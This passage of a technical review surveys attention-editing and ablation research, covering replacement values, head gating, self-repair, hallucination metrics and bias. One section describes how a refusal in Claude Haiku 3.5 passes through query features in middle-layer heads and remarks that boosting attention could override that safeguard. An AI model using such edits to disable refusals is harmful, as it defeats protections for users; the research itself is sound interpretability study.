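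Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers and moved the window through the model. The window covered nine of GPT-2's 48 layers or five of GPT-J's 28. Blocking this attention in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The model apparently collects the relation ("is owned by") first and then uses it to get the right fact about the subject.

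Attention delivered the fact, but much of the knowledge had come from feed-forward layers. By the middle layers, the vector at the subject's last token encoded many words related to the subject. In GPT-2, switching off the early feed-forward layers at that token removed about 88% of this related information, while switching off the attention layers removed less than 30%. But in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, a head's own parameters also linked the subject to the answer.

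A knockout can understate a link's importance, because other tokens may already hold the information from earlier layers. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to reduce this leakage. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that a route is unused, though a large drop is good evidence that it affects the answer.

Both models are now old, and the layers that matter in them aren't the same in every newer model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) switched off attention and feed-forward parts in several model families and found that models based on Qwen concentrate factual recall in early attention layers. Anyone editing attention to improve factual answers would have to locate the relevant layers again for each family.

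### Why the replacement value matters

An experimenter who removes part of a model has to put some value in its place, and no value is automatically neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, illustrate this with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in one detail. Suppose an internal unit has a value of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. A value of 2, halfway between them, would carry no information about which statement the model is reading. Zero is even lower than the false statement's value of 1, so setting the unit to zero signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does.

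They put every replacement on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the pair, and Δ is the unit's value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. Leaving the unit alone gives λ = 1, removing the information gives λ = 0, and swapping in the partner's value gives λ = −1. For the true statement in the example, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation gives λ = −2. Mean ablation gives a λ close to 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 for a pair whose two values are nearly equal, because Δ is then small. So two experimenters who both report "removing" the same unit may have made very different changes.

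The choice of replacement matters even more when researchers keep a proposed set of components and remove everything else, a common test of whether the set is sufficient. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the original prediction survived in 33% of cases when researchers replaced the rest of the model with zeros, but in only 3% when they used outputs from other texts. Zeros also remove components that counteracted the prediction, which makes the remaining set look better than it is. Zeros, means and resampled outputs gave results within seven points of one another when the experiment removed the proposed components and kept the rest.

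Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to make ablation less arbitrary by replacing a component with the constant that gives the lowest expected prediction error. Any remaining damage is then more likely to come from missing information than from a disruptive replacement. But any constant can still put the model into an internal state that no real text would produce.

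An unnatural state can also make an experiment succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs artificial examples in which an intervention produces the predicted behaviour by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that researchers have no independent record of a real network's mechanism to check such a result against. Similarly, an attention edit that raises an instruction's share from 0.01 to 0.50 may improve compliance through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. Success on the test examples would then be weaker evidence that the edit will work elsewhere.

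### Learning which heads a task needs

Testing heads one at a time misses how they work together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, trained one gate for every head at once. Unlike the gates in Heads of Security, theirs leave the attention weights alone and scale the head's whole output. With the model's own parameters fixed, training minimises

−Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

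The first term measures how badly the model predicts the correct text y after the prompt x with gates G. The second pushes every gate slightly up if λ is positive and slightly down if λ is negative. This λ is unrelated to the scale for replacement values. σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function σ that keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and a limit on the second term's size stops it from outweighing the first.

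A gate might stay near 1 because the head is necessary for the task, or only because nothing pushed the gate down. To distinguish these cases, Nam and colleagues trained the gates twice from the same starting point, once with pressure to raise them and once with pressure to lower them, and sorted the heads by the two results.

| Gate under upward pressure | Gate under downward pressure | Role of the head |
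|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating: the task benefits from it |
| Low | Low | Interfering: the task goes better without it |
| High | Low | Irrelevant: the task is much the same either way |

Switching heads on and off confirmed these roles in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On syntax questions, 63% of heads were irrelevant and about 26% were facilitating. On mathematics questions, 53% were facilitating.

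But when they repeated the training from ten random starting points, a head's role often changed. The table gives the percentage of heads in Llama 3.1 8B that were facilitating.

| Task | In at least one run | In all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68.5 | 1.4 |
| Common sense | 60.3 | 18.7 |
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 25.3 |

Many different sets of heads can do the syntax task, so almost no single head is necessary for it. A head that looks irrelevant in one run may be essential in another, where training has switched off its substitutes. Results from a single run, such as the gate ablations in Heads of Security, are therefore a poor basis for a permanent list of heads to edit.

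Nam and colleagues then looked for heads that specifically serve instruction following. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct six simple tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, in two formats. One format described the task in words and gave one example, and the other gave ten examples and no description. They trained gates on five tasks to keep performance in one format and destroy it in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth.

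Gates meant to destroy instruction following cut accuracy on plurals from 98% to 0% when the prompt described the task, but only from 98% to 92% when it gave ten examples. Gates meant to destroy learning from examples were less selective. They cut accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples, but also from 98% to 21% with a description. Across the six tasks, performance in the format meant to be preserved held up in three cases for descriptions and four for examples. Instruction following is therefore partly separable from other abilities at the level of heads, but intervening on those heads can do serious damage on one task and almost none on another.

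### When the cause lies before the attention

Refusal can also depend heavily on a few heads. That doesn't mean those heads determine what the model refuses, as an Anthropic study illustrates. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude Haiku 3.5 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

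Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain attention in terms of features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that become active for a recognisable concept. If the query and the key are each sums of features, the attention logit is a sum of interactions between pairs of features, one from each. A positive interaction raises attention to a token and a negative one lowers it.

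When the user states no harmful purpose, certain heads attend to the right option because a query feature for needing an answer interacts positively with a key feature for "correct answer". Goel and colleagues considered three reasons why this might fail when the user does state one.

The correct-answer feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, which is evidence against the explanation that the model no longer recognises the correct answer. The heads also often attended to the wrong option, which they should not have done if they were retrieving the right answer and a later layer was reversing it. The remaining explanation was interference with attention itself. A feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative was active in the query. Its interaction with features for harmful content in the keys was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations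 below the mean for randomly chosen pairs of features. It had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature.

Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result. A query can influence the output only through attention weights, so this is good evidence that the behaviour passes through attention in those heads. The assessment of harm and the tendency to refuse had formed in earlier layers.

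Someone who saw only the attention map might conclude that the model had trouble finding the right answer, and increase the attention it pays to that answer. That might well raise accuracy, although Goel and colleagues didn't test it. It would also override a safeguard while leaving the model's assessment of the request unchanged. A behaviour can depend on attention even when its cause lies earlier in the model, and whether editing attention is a repair depends on what that cause is.

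Some of the mechanism remains unexplained. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore accuracy, perhaps because several features in several layers contribute to the assessment. Strengthening it on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statement, but the study doesn't establish which part of the later training caused the change. Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one narrow type of question.

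### Heads that do several things

Editing the answer-selection heads in that study could affect more than multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine one of these heads on ordinary text, and none of the examples where it was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head also worked in tasks such as labelling the sentiment of a text and in dialogue between two speakers. Their best guess is that it helps the model repeat something it has already marked as relevant, though they don't yet have a description precise enough to test. An edit that made this head attend to correct options could therefore affect any text in which the model refers back to earlier material.

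Another head, known for measuring the length of a line of text, turned out to have three apparently unrelated functions. It attended from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the first, as in 1776, which the model processes as "1" and "776". Unexpectedly, the year pattern was strong for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. Tests on line breaks alone would not have revealed the word and year functions.

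A third head shows why labels on the text may not be enough to control an edit. This head tends to link places that don't belong together. In a passage about Zambia, it gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. An edit to this head that targeted the words about Zambia would have missed the information copied to "a".

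Some groups of heads seem fairly specialised. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%, while general ability fell by only 1.0%. Zeroing five random heads cut GSM8K performance by about 6%. Mean ablation of the selected heads gave similar drops of 36.3% and 1.0%, so the result doesn't depend on using zeros.

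This is better evidence of selectivity than a drop on the target task alone. However, removing the same five heads hurt plain arithmetic even more, reducing performance by 60.2%. An edit aimed at word problems would also have changed arithmetic, which would be a side effect for a user who cared about sums. A small change in average ability can also hide a large loss on something the average barely covers. This is a realistic concern because the extra functions in the HeadVis examples were ones that nobody would have thought to test.

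### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, because later parts of the model may compensate for its loss. Measuring this requires two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect of an ablation is the change in that score once the later layers have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

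self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the word was replaced. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

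An earlier explanation for backup components was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as the general cause because their model was trained without it. They also warned that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even after removing single heads, a less drastic change than removing a whole layer. It occurred on general text and in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct word's score.

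Part of the effect needs no backup at all. Before computing its final scores, a model divides its vector by a number S that reflects the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything that remains counts for more. With the later parts held fixed, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

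Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have come back, although no other part of the model has acted differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, but they describe the figure as rough. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the vector most.

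Real backup heads also exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on a well-studied task, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the correct name. The correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 when all three were removed, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

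The three main heads clearly affect the answer, but they aren't necessary for it. Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every measurement on the intact model. To find backups, they compared the effect of removing each head before and after removing the main ones. The resulting ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The advantage was less clear elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

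*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about experiments that replace one component's output with its output on another text. The measured effect includes that component's interactions with others, so a component whose importance depends on the others can seem to have no effect or an exaggerated one.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on after an ablation. In their account, some later units always push against the signal from an earlier one, and removing the signal merely removes the opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by changing the strength of the earlier signal in steps. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, a later unit's contribution to the answer was roughly

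own contribution + γλ

where γ is fixed for each unit and negative for those that oppose the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. A backup that waited for the signal to disappear would have produced a bend instead of a line.

The evidence comes mainly from one task and from individual neurons, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere. It also fits much of what Gong and colleagues saw, since their backups were already contributing 0.57 before any ablation. If the account extends to attention heads in larger models, compensation would begin with the smallest change and grow in proportion to it. Even a mild attention edit would then lose part of its effect, and making the edit stronger wouldn't overcome the compensation.

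Self-repair is a particular problem for methods that edit only a few heads. PASTA tests heads one at a time, so it could give a low rank to a head that matters only when others fail. If an edit suppresses a planted command in some heads, the unedited backup heads could still pass the command on. InstABoost and Heads of Security avoid this problem by covering every head, but later feed-forward layers can still offset part of the change. A weak result from an attention edit could therefore mean that the edited heads don't matter, or that they matter a great deal but the model has other ways to produce the same answer.

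## Whether gains against hallucination and bias come from better-placed attention

When a model describes an object that isn't in a photograph, it may have attended too little to the photograph. Researchers have offered similar explanations for summaries that stray from their source and for classifiers that treat men and women differently. Their attention edits often improve scores on standard tests. But a score can also improve because a model says less or answers "yes" more often, so researchers need further controls to show that attention was the problem.

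### Boosting attention to an image

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and reads them along with the prompt's text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that much of this research uses, has 576 tokens per image. In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) took cases where LLaVA had invented an object and reran the model without the image, giving it only the text written up to that point. LLaVA often produced the same object again. The researchers concluded that it had been continuing its own text and neglecting the image.

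Their method, PAI, edits the logits of the image tokens each time the model chooses a word. If n is the latest token, the new logit is

s′(n, j) = s(n, j) + α · |s(n, j)| if token j belongs to the image

This is a boost with B = α|s|, so its size varies by token. When α is 0.5, a logit of 4 gets a B of 2, which multiplies the unnormalised weight by 7.4, while a logit of 0.2 gets a B of only 0.1. Liu and colleagues wanted to intervene little in heads that attend little to the image, but a logit of −4 also gets a B of 2, so the formula strongly boosts some image tokens that the head was largely ignoring.

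PAI also has a second step, which lowers the probability of words the model would have chosen without the image:

p′ = γ · p(with image) − (γ − 1) · p(without image)

where γ is usually 1.1. The method is therefore not a pure attention edit.

Liu and colleagues measured hallucination with CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects in a caption with a list of objects people marked in the image. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions with at least one object that isn't on the list, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of all object mentions that aren't on it. Lower is better for both. F1 combines the accuracy of the mentions with the share of real objects that the caption includes. The table shows LLaVA's results at different strengths.

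| α | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |

Every edited row used the same second step, so on LLaVA the gain must depend on the attention edit. On MiniGPT-4, another open model, the second step mattered more. Raising γ from 1.1 to 2.0 with α unchanged cut CHAIR-S from 21.2 to 8.4.

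The F1 scores also allow a rough estimate of how many real objects LLaVA stopped mentioning. If precision is 100 minus CHAIR-I, the unedited captions included about 68% of the real objects, falling to about 62% at α = 0.5 and 47% at α = 0.6. At 0.5, PAI removed more than half of the invented objects and less than a tenth of the real ones, which is a good trade-off. At 0.6, much of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects overall.

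Later methods are more selective about where attention should go. *BOS Summary* describes one that boosts image attention only in middle layers and another that moves it from sinks in the image to patches with content. *SAGE* (2026) concentrates or spreads attention depending on how the attention map compares with Grad-CAM, a separate map of which image regions support a concept. Across five models, its CHAIR-S ranged from 21.1 to 25.7 with Grad-CAM and from 38.3 to 54.2 with attention maps alone. The sceptics' warning about using attention maps to choose edits seems to apply here too.

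Newer models also show gains. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) reports that its method reduces hallucination in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B and beat other methods on five of six measures.

### How CHAIR can improve without better attention

A shorter caption has fewer chances to be wrong. If each object a model mentions has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a caption with eight objects has a 57% chance of containing an invented one, and a caption with four has a 34% chance. Halving the number of objects therefore cuts CHAIR-S substantially, even though each mention is as unreliable as before. Shortening captions can also lower CHAIR-I, because captions tend to become less accurate as they go on.

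In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped around invented objects. They then ablated heads one at a time and kept the 32 with the largest effect on the probability of the invented words. They trained a small add-on for those heads and lowered the scores of object words whenever the heads attended weakly to the image. This method uses attention to decide where and when to intervene, but does not edit attention weights directly.

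On 400 images, CHAIR-S fell from 37.0 to 23.0. The average caption also shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects it mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues then gave both versions the same limits on length. These rows from their results allow a comparison at nearly equal length:

| Model and limit | Average words | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 128 tokens | 84.2 | 51.3 | 17.9 |
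| Original, 64 tokens | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| With both interventions, 128 tokens | 43.7 | 21.5 | 9.2 |

Under the same 128-token limit, the interventions cut CHAIR-S by 58%, but stopping the original model at 64 tokens cut it by 45%. Compared with the original model at 64 tokens, the interventions reduced CHAIR-S by only 23%, and the difference in CHAIR-I was within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect, since a limit can cut a caption off mid-description, but it suggests that most of the 58% reduction comes from shorter captions.

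The penalty on object words, used without the add-on, left captions at 62 words and reduced CHAIR-S from 37.0 to 31.0. Its effect on CHAIR-I was not statistically significant. The gain that clearly doesn't depend on shorter captions is therefore modest.

PAI needs the same check. Its F1 scores rule out the worst case at moderate strength, and GPT-4V rated its LLaVA captions as more accurate and slightly more detailed on a sample of 50 images. But Liu and colleagues did not report caption lengths with their CHAIR scores, so a reader can't tell how much of the drop in those scores came from shorter captions that left out the less reliable later sentences.

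### How POPE can improve while hallucination gets worse

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids the length problem by asking questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. The rest ask about absent objects, which come from three sets: random objects, common objects, and objects that often appear with those in the image.

PAI raised LLaVA's accuracy on single POPE questions from 84.8% to 85.8%. Liu and colleagues expected a small effect, because a one-word answer leaves little earlier text for the model to continue. But even a small gain is hard to interpret if the model's share of "yes" answers also changes.

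*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) demonstrated this with contrastive decoding, a family of methods related to PAI's second step. The best known, VCD, compares the model's output for an image with its output for a noisy copy and favours answers that depend on the clear version. The paper compared VCD with a deliberately useless fix that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the model was nearly undecided. The table gives percentages for LLaVA on POPE's random objects. The last two columns follow from the first two because exactly half of the objects are present.

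| Method | Correct | Answered "yes" | Present objects recognised | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| Close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |

The original model answered "yes" too rarely, so pushing it towards "yes" raised accuracy. The useless fix did better than VCD. With VCD, the model affirmed absent objects, the error POPE was meant to detect, more than three times as often. On another dataset, where LLaVA already answered "yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. VCD also made CHAIR scores slightly worse.

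Yin and colleagues found a second source of false gains. In many papers, the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, while VCD discards improbable answers first. If "no" has a probability of 91.2%, random choice still gives "yes" 8.8% of the time, but the discarding rule always gives "no". That rule alone produced much of VCD's improvement over random choice. PAI's main gains don't have this flaw, because Liu and colleagues compared PAI with an unedited model that chose words the same way.

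An accuracy figure on POPE is weak evidence without the share of "yes" answers, though none of this shows that attention edits produce false gains there. The direction of the bias also varies. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) found that most models tended to wrongly answer "yes" when shown altered images. An edit that only pushes answers one way would help on one test and hurt on the other.

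### Whether the choice of heads or tokens matters

If an edit works because it puts attention in a better place, the same edit in random places should work less well. Sandhu and colleagues retrained their add-on on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer. On 200 images, CHAIR-S was 10.0 with the selected heads and 40.0 with the random ones, which was no better than with no add-on. The choice of heads clearly mattered, but the add-on had learned from short human captions, so the selected heads may have been better for learning brevity as well as accuracy.

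*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) reports a simpler test that suppressed 15% of the heads in each layer. Suppressing the heads that attended most to the image roughly doubled hallucination, so those heads contribute to accurate descriptions. Suppressing the heads that attended least to it reduced hallucination but made the captions shorter and lowered F1. Sandhu and colleagues also retested SPIN, an existing method that suppresses heads with low image attention, and found no consistent benefit under fixed length limits.

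A better-controlled gain comes from changing value vectors. *Focus Matters* (2026) altered the value vectors of image tokens that received little attention during one phase of processing. This reduced CHAIR far more than altering those of random or high-attention tokens, without a comparable loss of caption quality. Attention weights can therefore help locate a useful intervention, even when the intervention does not change them.

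Evidence is mixed on whether models attend too little to images. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) found that the attention heads whose removal most reduced hallucination favoured text over the image. But in *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), attention to the image often stayed high as a hallucination began, and in one case it peaked at the layer that produced the wrong word. The model may have attended to the wrong part of the image or misread the right part, and increasing attention to the image would not fix either problem.

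More attention to the image sometimes helps. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) studied models that failed to recheck an image when they should have. Doubling the weights on image tokens in every head at that point raised one reasoning model's accuracy by 18.2%. This is good evidence that those models used the image too little, though a uniform edit can't show which heads were responsible. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) adds that increasing attention to the image necessarily takes it away from the text, so the benefit could come from either change.

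The gains also depend on the type of error. When *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) increased PAI's strength, LLaVA improved on POPE but not consistently on questions about how objects relate to one another. Liu and colleagues had also seen no noticeable gain on questions about relations and comparisons.

The broadest retest, *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026), covers six methods, including two that adjust attention, on three models and three benchmarks. It concludes that reported gains may be misleading because standard scores favour cautious answers, and that the gains do not reliably carry over to wider image reasoning. The most credible captioning gains are those that remain when captions are the same length and still mention the real objects. PAI at moderate strength has passed only part of that test.

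### Gaze heads: control over what a model describes

The clearest evidence that attention controls a description comes from *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), a study with a different aim. Gandikota and Bau gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They scored every head by how much it attended to the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions and 500 strips. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the description.

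Gandikota and Bau then forced all the image attention in these heads onto one chosen panel. When asked for the main event in the strip, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The same edit reached 14.6% on random heads. On all the heads it reached 0.9%, because the output became nonsense. These controls show that not every strong disturbance has this effect. They also fit the doubling experiment, where a much milder edit to every head helped.

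The effect carried over to photographs. When the team directed the gaze heads to the area around a chosen object and asked what was there, the model named the object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they edited other heads.

Controlling what a model describes does not guarantee that the description is accurate. In the comic test, another model judged which of the six panels an answer matched best, so an answer could count as a success even if it included an invented detail about the right panel. The photograph test checked the object's name, but the experimenters had already located a real object for the model to find. Neither test asked about an absent object, and Gandikota and Bau leave open whether these heads affect hallucination.

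In one of their examples, the edit controlled which panel of a strip the model described, but the account of the strip as a whole was wrong. When they changed the target panel every 50 tokens, the descriptions changed to match. Yet the model numbered its entries from 1 to 9, although the strip had six panels, and two consecutive entries were identical.

Reading a panel is also only one step in answering a question about it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 32 heads that read the relevant part of an image, and 23 of them were among the 100 published gaze heads. That list included only 4 of the 16 heads that relayed the information and 3 of the 18 that helped determine where to look. Pointing the gaze heads at the right place may not correct an error in one of these other steps.

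Gaze heads may be of little help in the models that hallucination researchers have studied most. The best result for LLaVA-1.5 was 39.0%, in its 13-billion-parameter version, and Gandikota and Bau found no comparable set of heads in the LLaVA family. They suspect, but haven't directly tested, that gaze heads form when developers train the image encoder together with the language model, which LLaVA's developers did not do.

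### Editing attention to a source text

A summary can contradict an article that the model has in front of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, tried to prevent this with a method called GAME. It builds on the lookback ratio, which compares a head's attention to the source with its attention to the text the model has already written:

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(written text))

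Each A is the average attention weight per token in that part. GPT-4o labelled short pieces of model-written summaries as supported or hallucinated. Wang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict those labels from every head's lookback ratio.

GAME generates eight tokens at a time. If the classifier gives a piece a low score, the model writes it again with the edited weights

softmax(s + η · Δ · b)

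Here η is the strength and b is a bias towards the source. GAME sets Δ separately for each head, using the gradient of the classifier's score. Δ is 1 if a higher lookback ratio would raise the score, −1 if it would lower it and 0 if the effect is small. Some heads therefore attend less to the source. If no attempt passes, GAME keeps the one with the highest score.

The table gives the share of 1,000 summaries from XSum, a set of news articles, in which GPT-4o found no hallucination. All results are for Llama-2-7B.

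| Method | Share without hallucination |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.490 |
| GAME, same direction in every head | 0.539 |
| GAME, same bias for every source token | 0.543 |
| Resampling with a similar classifier, no attention edit | 0.583 |
| GAME | 0.590 |

Choosing a direction for each head improved results by about five percentage points, which supports the idea that placement matters. But resampling, which generates several versions of each piece and keeps the one the classifier rates best, came within seven summaries out of 1,000 of GAME without changing attention. On a question-answering test, resampling did slightly better, scoring 0.742 against GAME's 0.732. GAME's clear advantage is speed, since it takes 2.7 seconds per summary and resampling takes 18.9.

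The classifier may therefore account for much of the gain. A useful control would be to edit heads in random directions, generate the same number of attempts and use the classifier to select among them. GPT-4o labelled the training data and also judged the XSum results, so GAME may partly have learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o rates highly.

Another doubt is that some of GAME's effect may come from changing how active the heads are, without directing them to the relevant facts. Wang and colleagues set the bias b to 1/i for the i-th token. With η and Δ both at 1, this multiplies the first token's unnormalised weight by 2.7 but the hundredth token's by only 1.01. The edit therefore acts mostly on the opening tokens, and in Llama models the first is usually an attention sink. Spreading the bias evenly over the source worked less well.

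*COMPASS* (2025) continuously adjusts attention heads as the model writes, using a running measure of how much the model relies on the source, and reports lower hallucination than resampling with the classifier. More than one method has therefore produced gains on text tasks, but the evidence that attention placement causes these gains is weaker than the evidence that they exist.

### Attention temperature and social bias

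Bias edits rest on a similar diagnosis. An earlier training method flattened attention on the theory that models become biased when they fix on a few stereotyped words. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, tested that theory by changing the temperature of attention after training:

softmax(β · QKᵀ / √d) V

β is the inverse of the temperature t, so here values below 1 flatten the weights. The same β applies in every layer. Zayed and colleagues used BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to detect sexist tweets and toxic comments. For each model and dataset, they tried values from 0 to 10 and kept the fairest one that cost less than 3% of performance on validation data.

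Their main measure was demographic parity:

DP = 1 − |P(flagged, original gender words) − P(flagged, swapped gender words)|

A DP of 1 is the fairest score. The table shows the chosen β and the change in DP.

| Dataset | BERT: β | BERT: change in DP | RoBERTa: β | RoBERTa: change in DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.5 | +1.87% | 4 | +0.94% |
| Wikipedia | 0.3 | +2.72% | 9 | +2.32% |
| Jigsaw | 0.4 | +2.28% | 0.5 | +0.60% |

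Four of the six best settings flattened attention and two sharpened it considerably, which counts against the theory that biased models always attend too narrowly. Zayed and colleagues suggest that widening attention helps when the model was focusing on stereotyped words, and does harm when it brings such words in. Their explanation is plausible, but an improvement can't confirm it because β doesn't distinguish gendered words from any others.

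A classifier can also score a perfect 1 on DP by flagging everything or nothing. As β approached 0 and attention became uniform, fairness rose while performance fell, so the limit on lost performance matters. DP also compares only averages. If swapping "he" and "she" makes ten harmless comments look toxic and ten toxic ones look harmless, the changes cancel and DP is still 1.

Zayed and colleagues measured other kinds of bias, such as religious bias, by adding up the gaps between a model's overall AUC (the same measure as AUROC) and its AUC on comments about each group. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and other debiasing methods, temperature scaling most often came first among the methods applied after training, even though they had tuned β only for gender. It lowered AUC by at most 3.5%. Randomly disturbing the model's parameters did worse, and in a separate test of text generation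 it increased toxicity, while temperature scaling reduced toxicity.

A small fairness gain therefore remains under the performance limit and in comparison with a random control. Simpler methods can sometimes do as well or better. Adding training examples with swapped gender words improved DP more in two of the six cases and came within 0.1 points in two others. The test sentences were also simple templates that covered only two genders.

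The newer *AtPatch Debugging Transformers via Hot Fixing Over Attention* (2026) observes that unfair models often attend too much to protected attributes, such as gender, and redistributes that attention while the model runs. Targeting particular words comes closer to testing for misplaced attention than setting one temperature for the whole model does. But Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers used gendered words while giving them almost no attention, so a method that looks for excessive attention could miss such a model's bias.

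## What the edits cost in relevance, facts and general ability

Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so boosting some text always takes attention from other text. The answer may hardly change if that attention comes from an attention sink, but it may go off topic or become wrong if the attention comes from the user's question or a figure in a document. The rule-competition theory predicts this over-focus, but it can't predict how much a real model loses, so that has to be measured.

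### Fluency and relevance as the edit gets stronger

Guardieiro and colleagues tested several methods at increasing strengths on two of their tasks, expressing sadness and seeking power. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each answer one score from 0 to 2 for fluency and another for relevance to the user's question.

Activation steering made the model's output less fluent. In one example, the model was asked to define art in a sad voice. DiffMean, a common steering method, shifted the model's internal vectors by the average difference between those for sad text and those for other text. At a strength of 0.4, the answer was readable and on topic. At 0.6, it was a string of phrases about loss and grief, with no complete thought.

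With SpotLight, the output stayed fluent but its relevance dropped steeply. At a target share of 0.2, the model's answer opened with a sigh and then defined art, but at 0.4 the answer only described feeling sad. With InstABoost, fluency and relevance both declined slowly as the multiplier rose from 3 to 19. At 19 the model still answered the question, though the fluency score for this example fell from 2 to 1.

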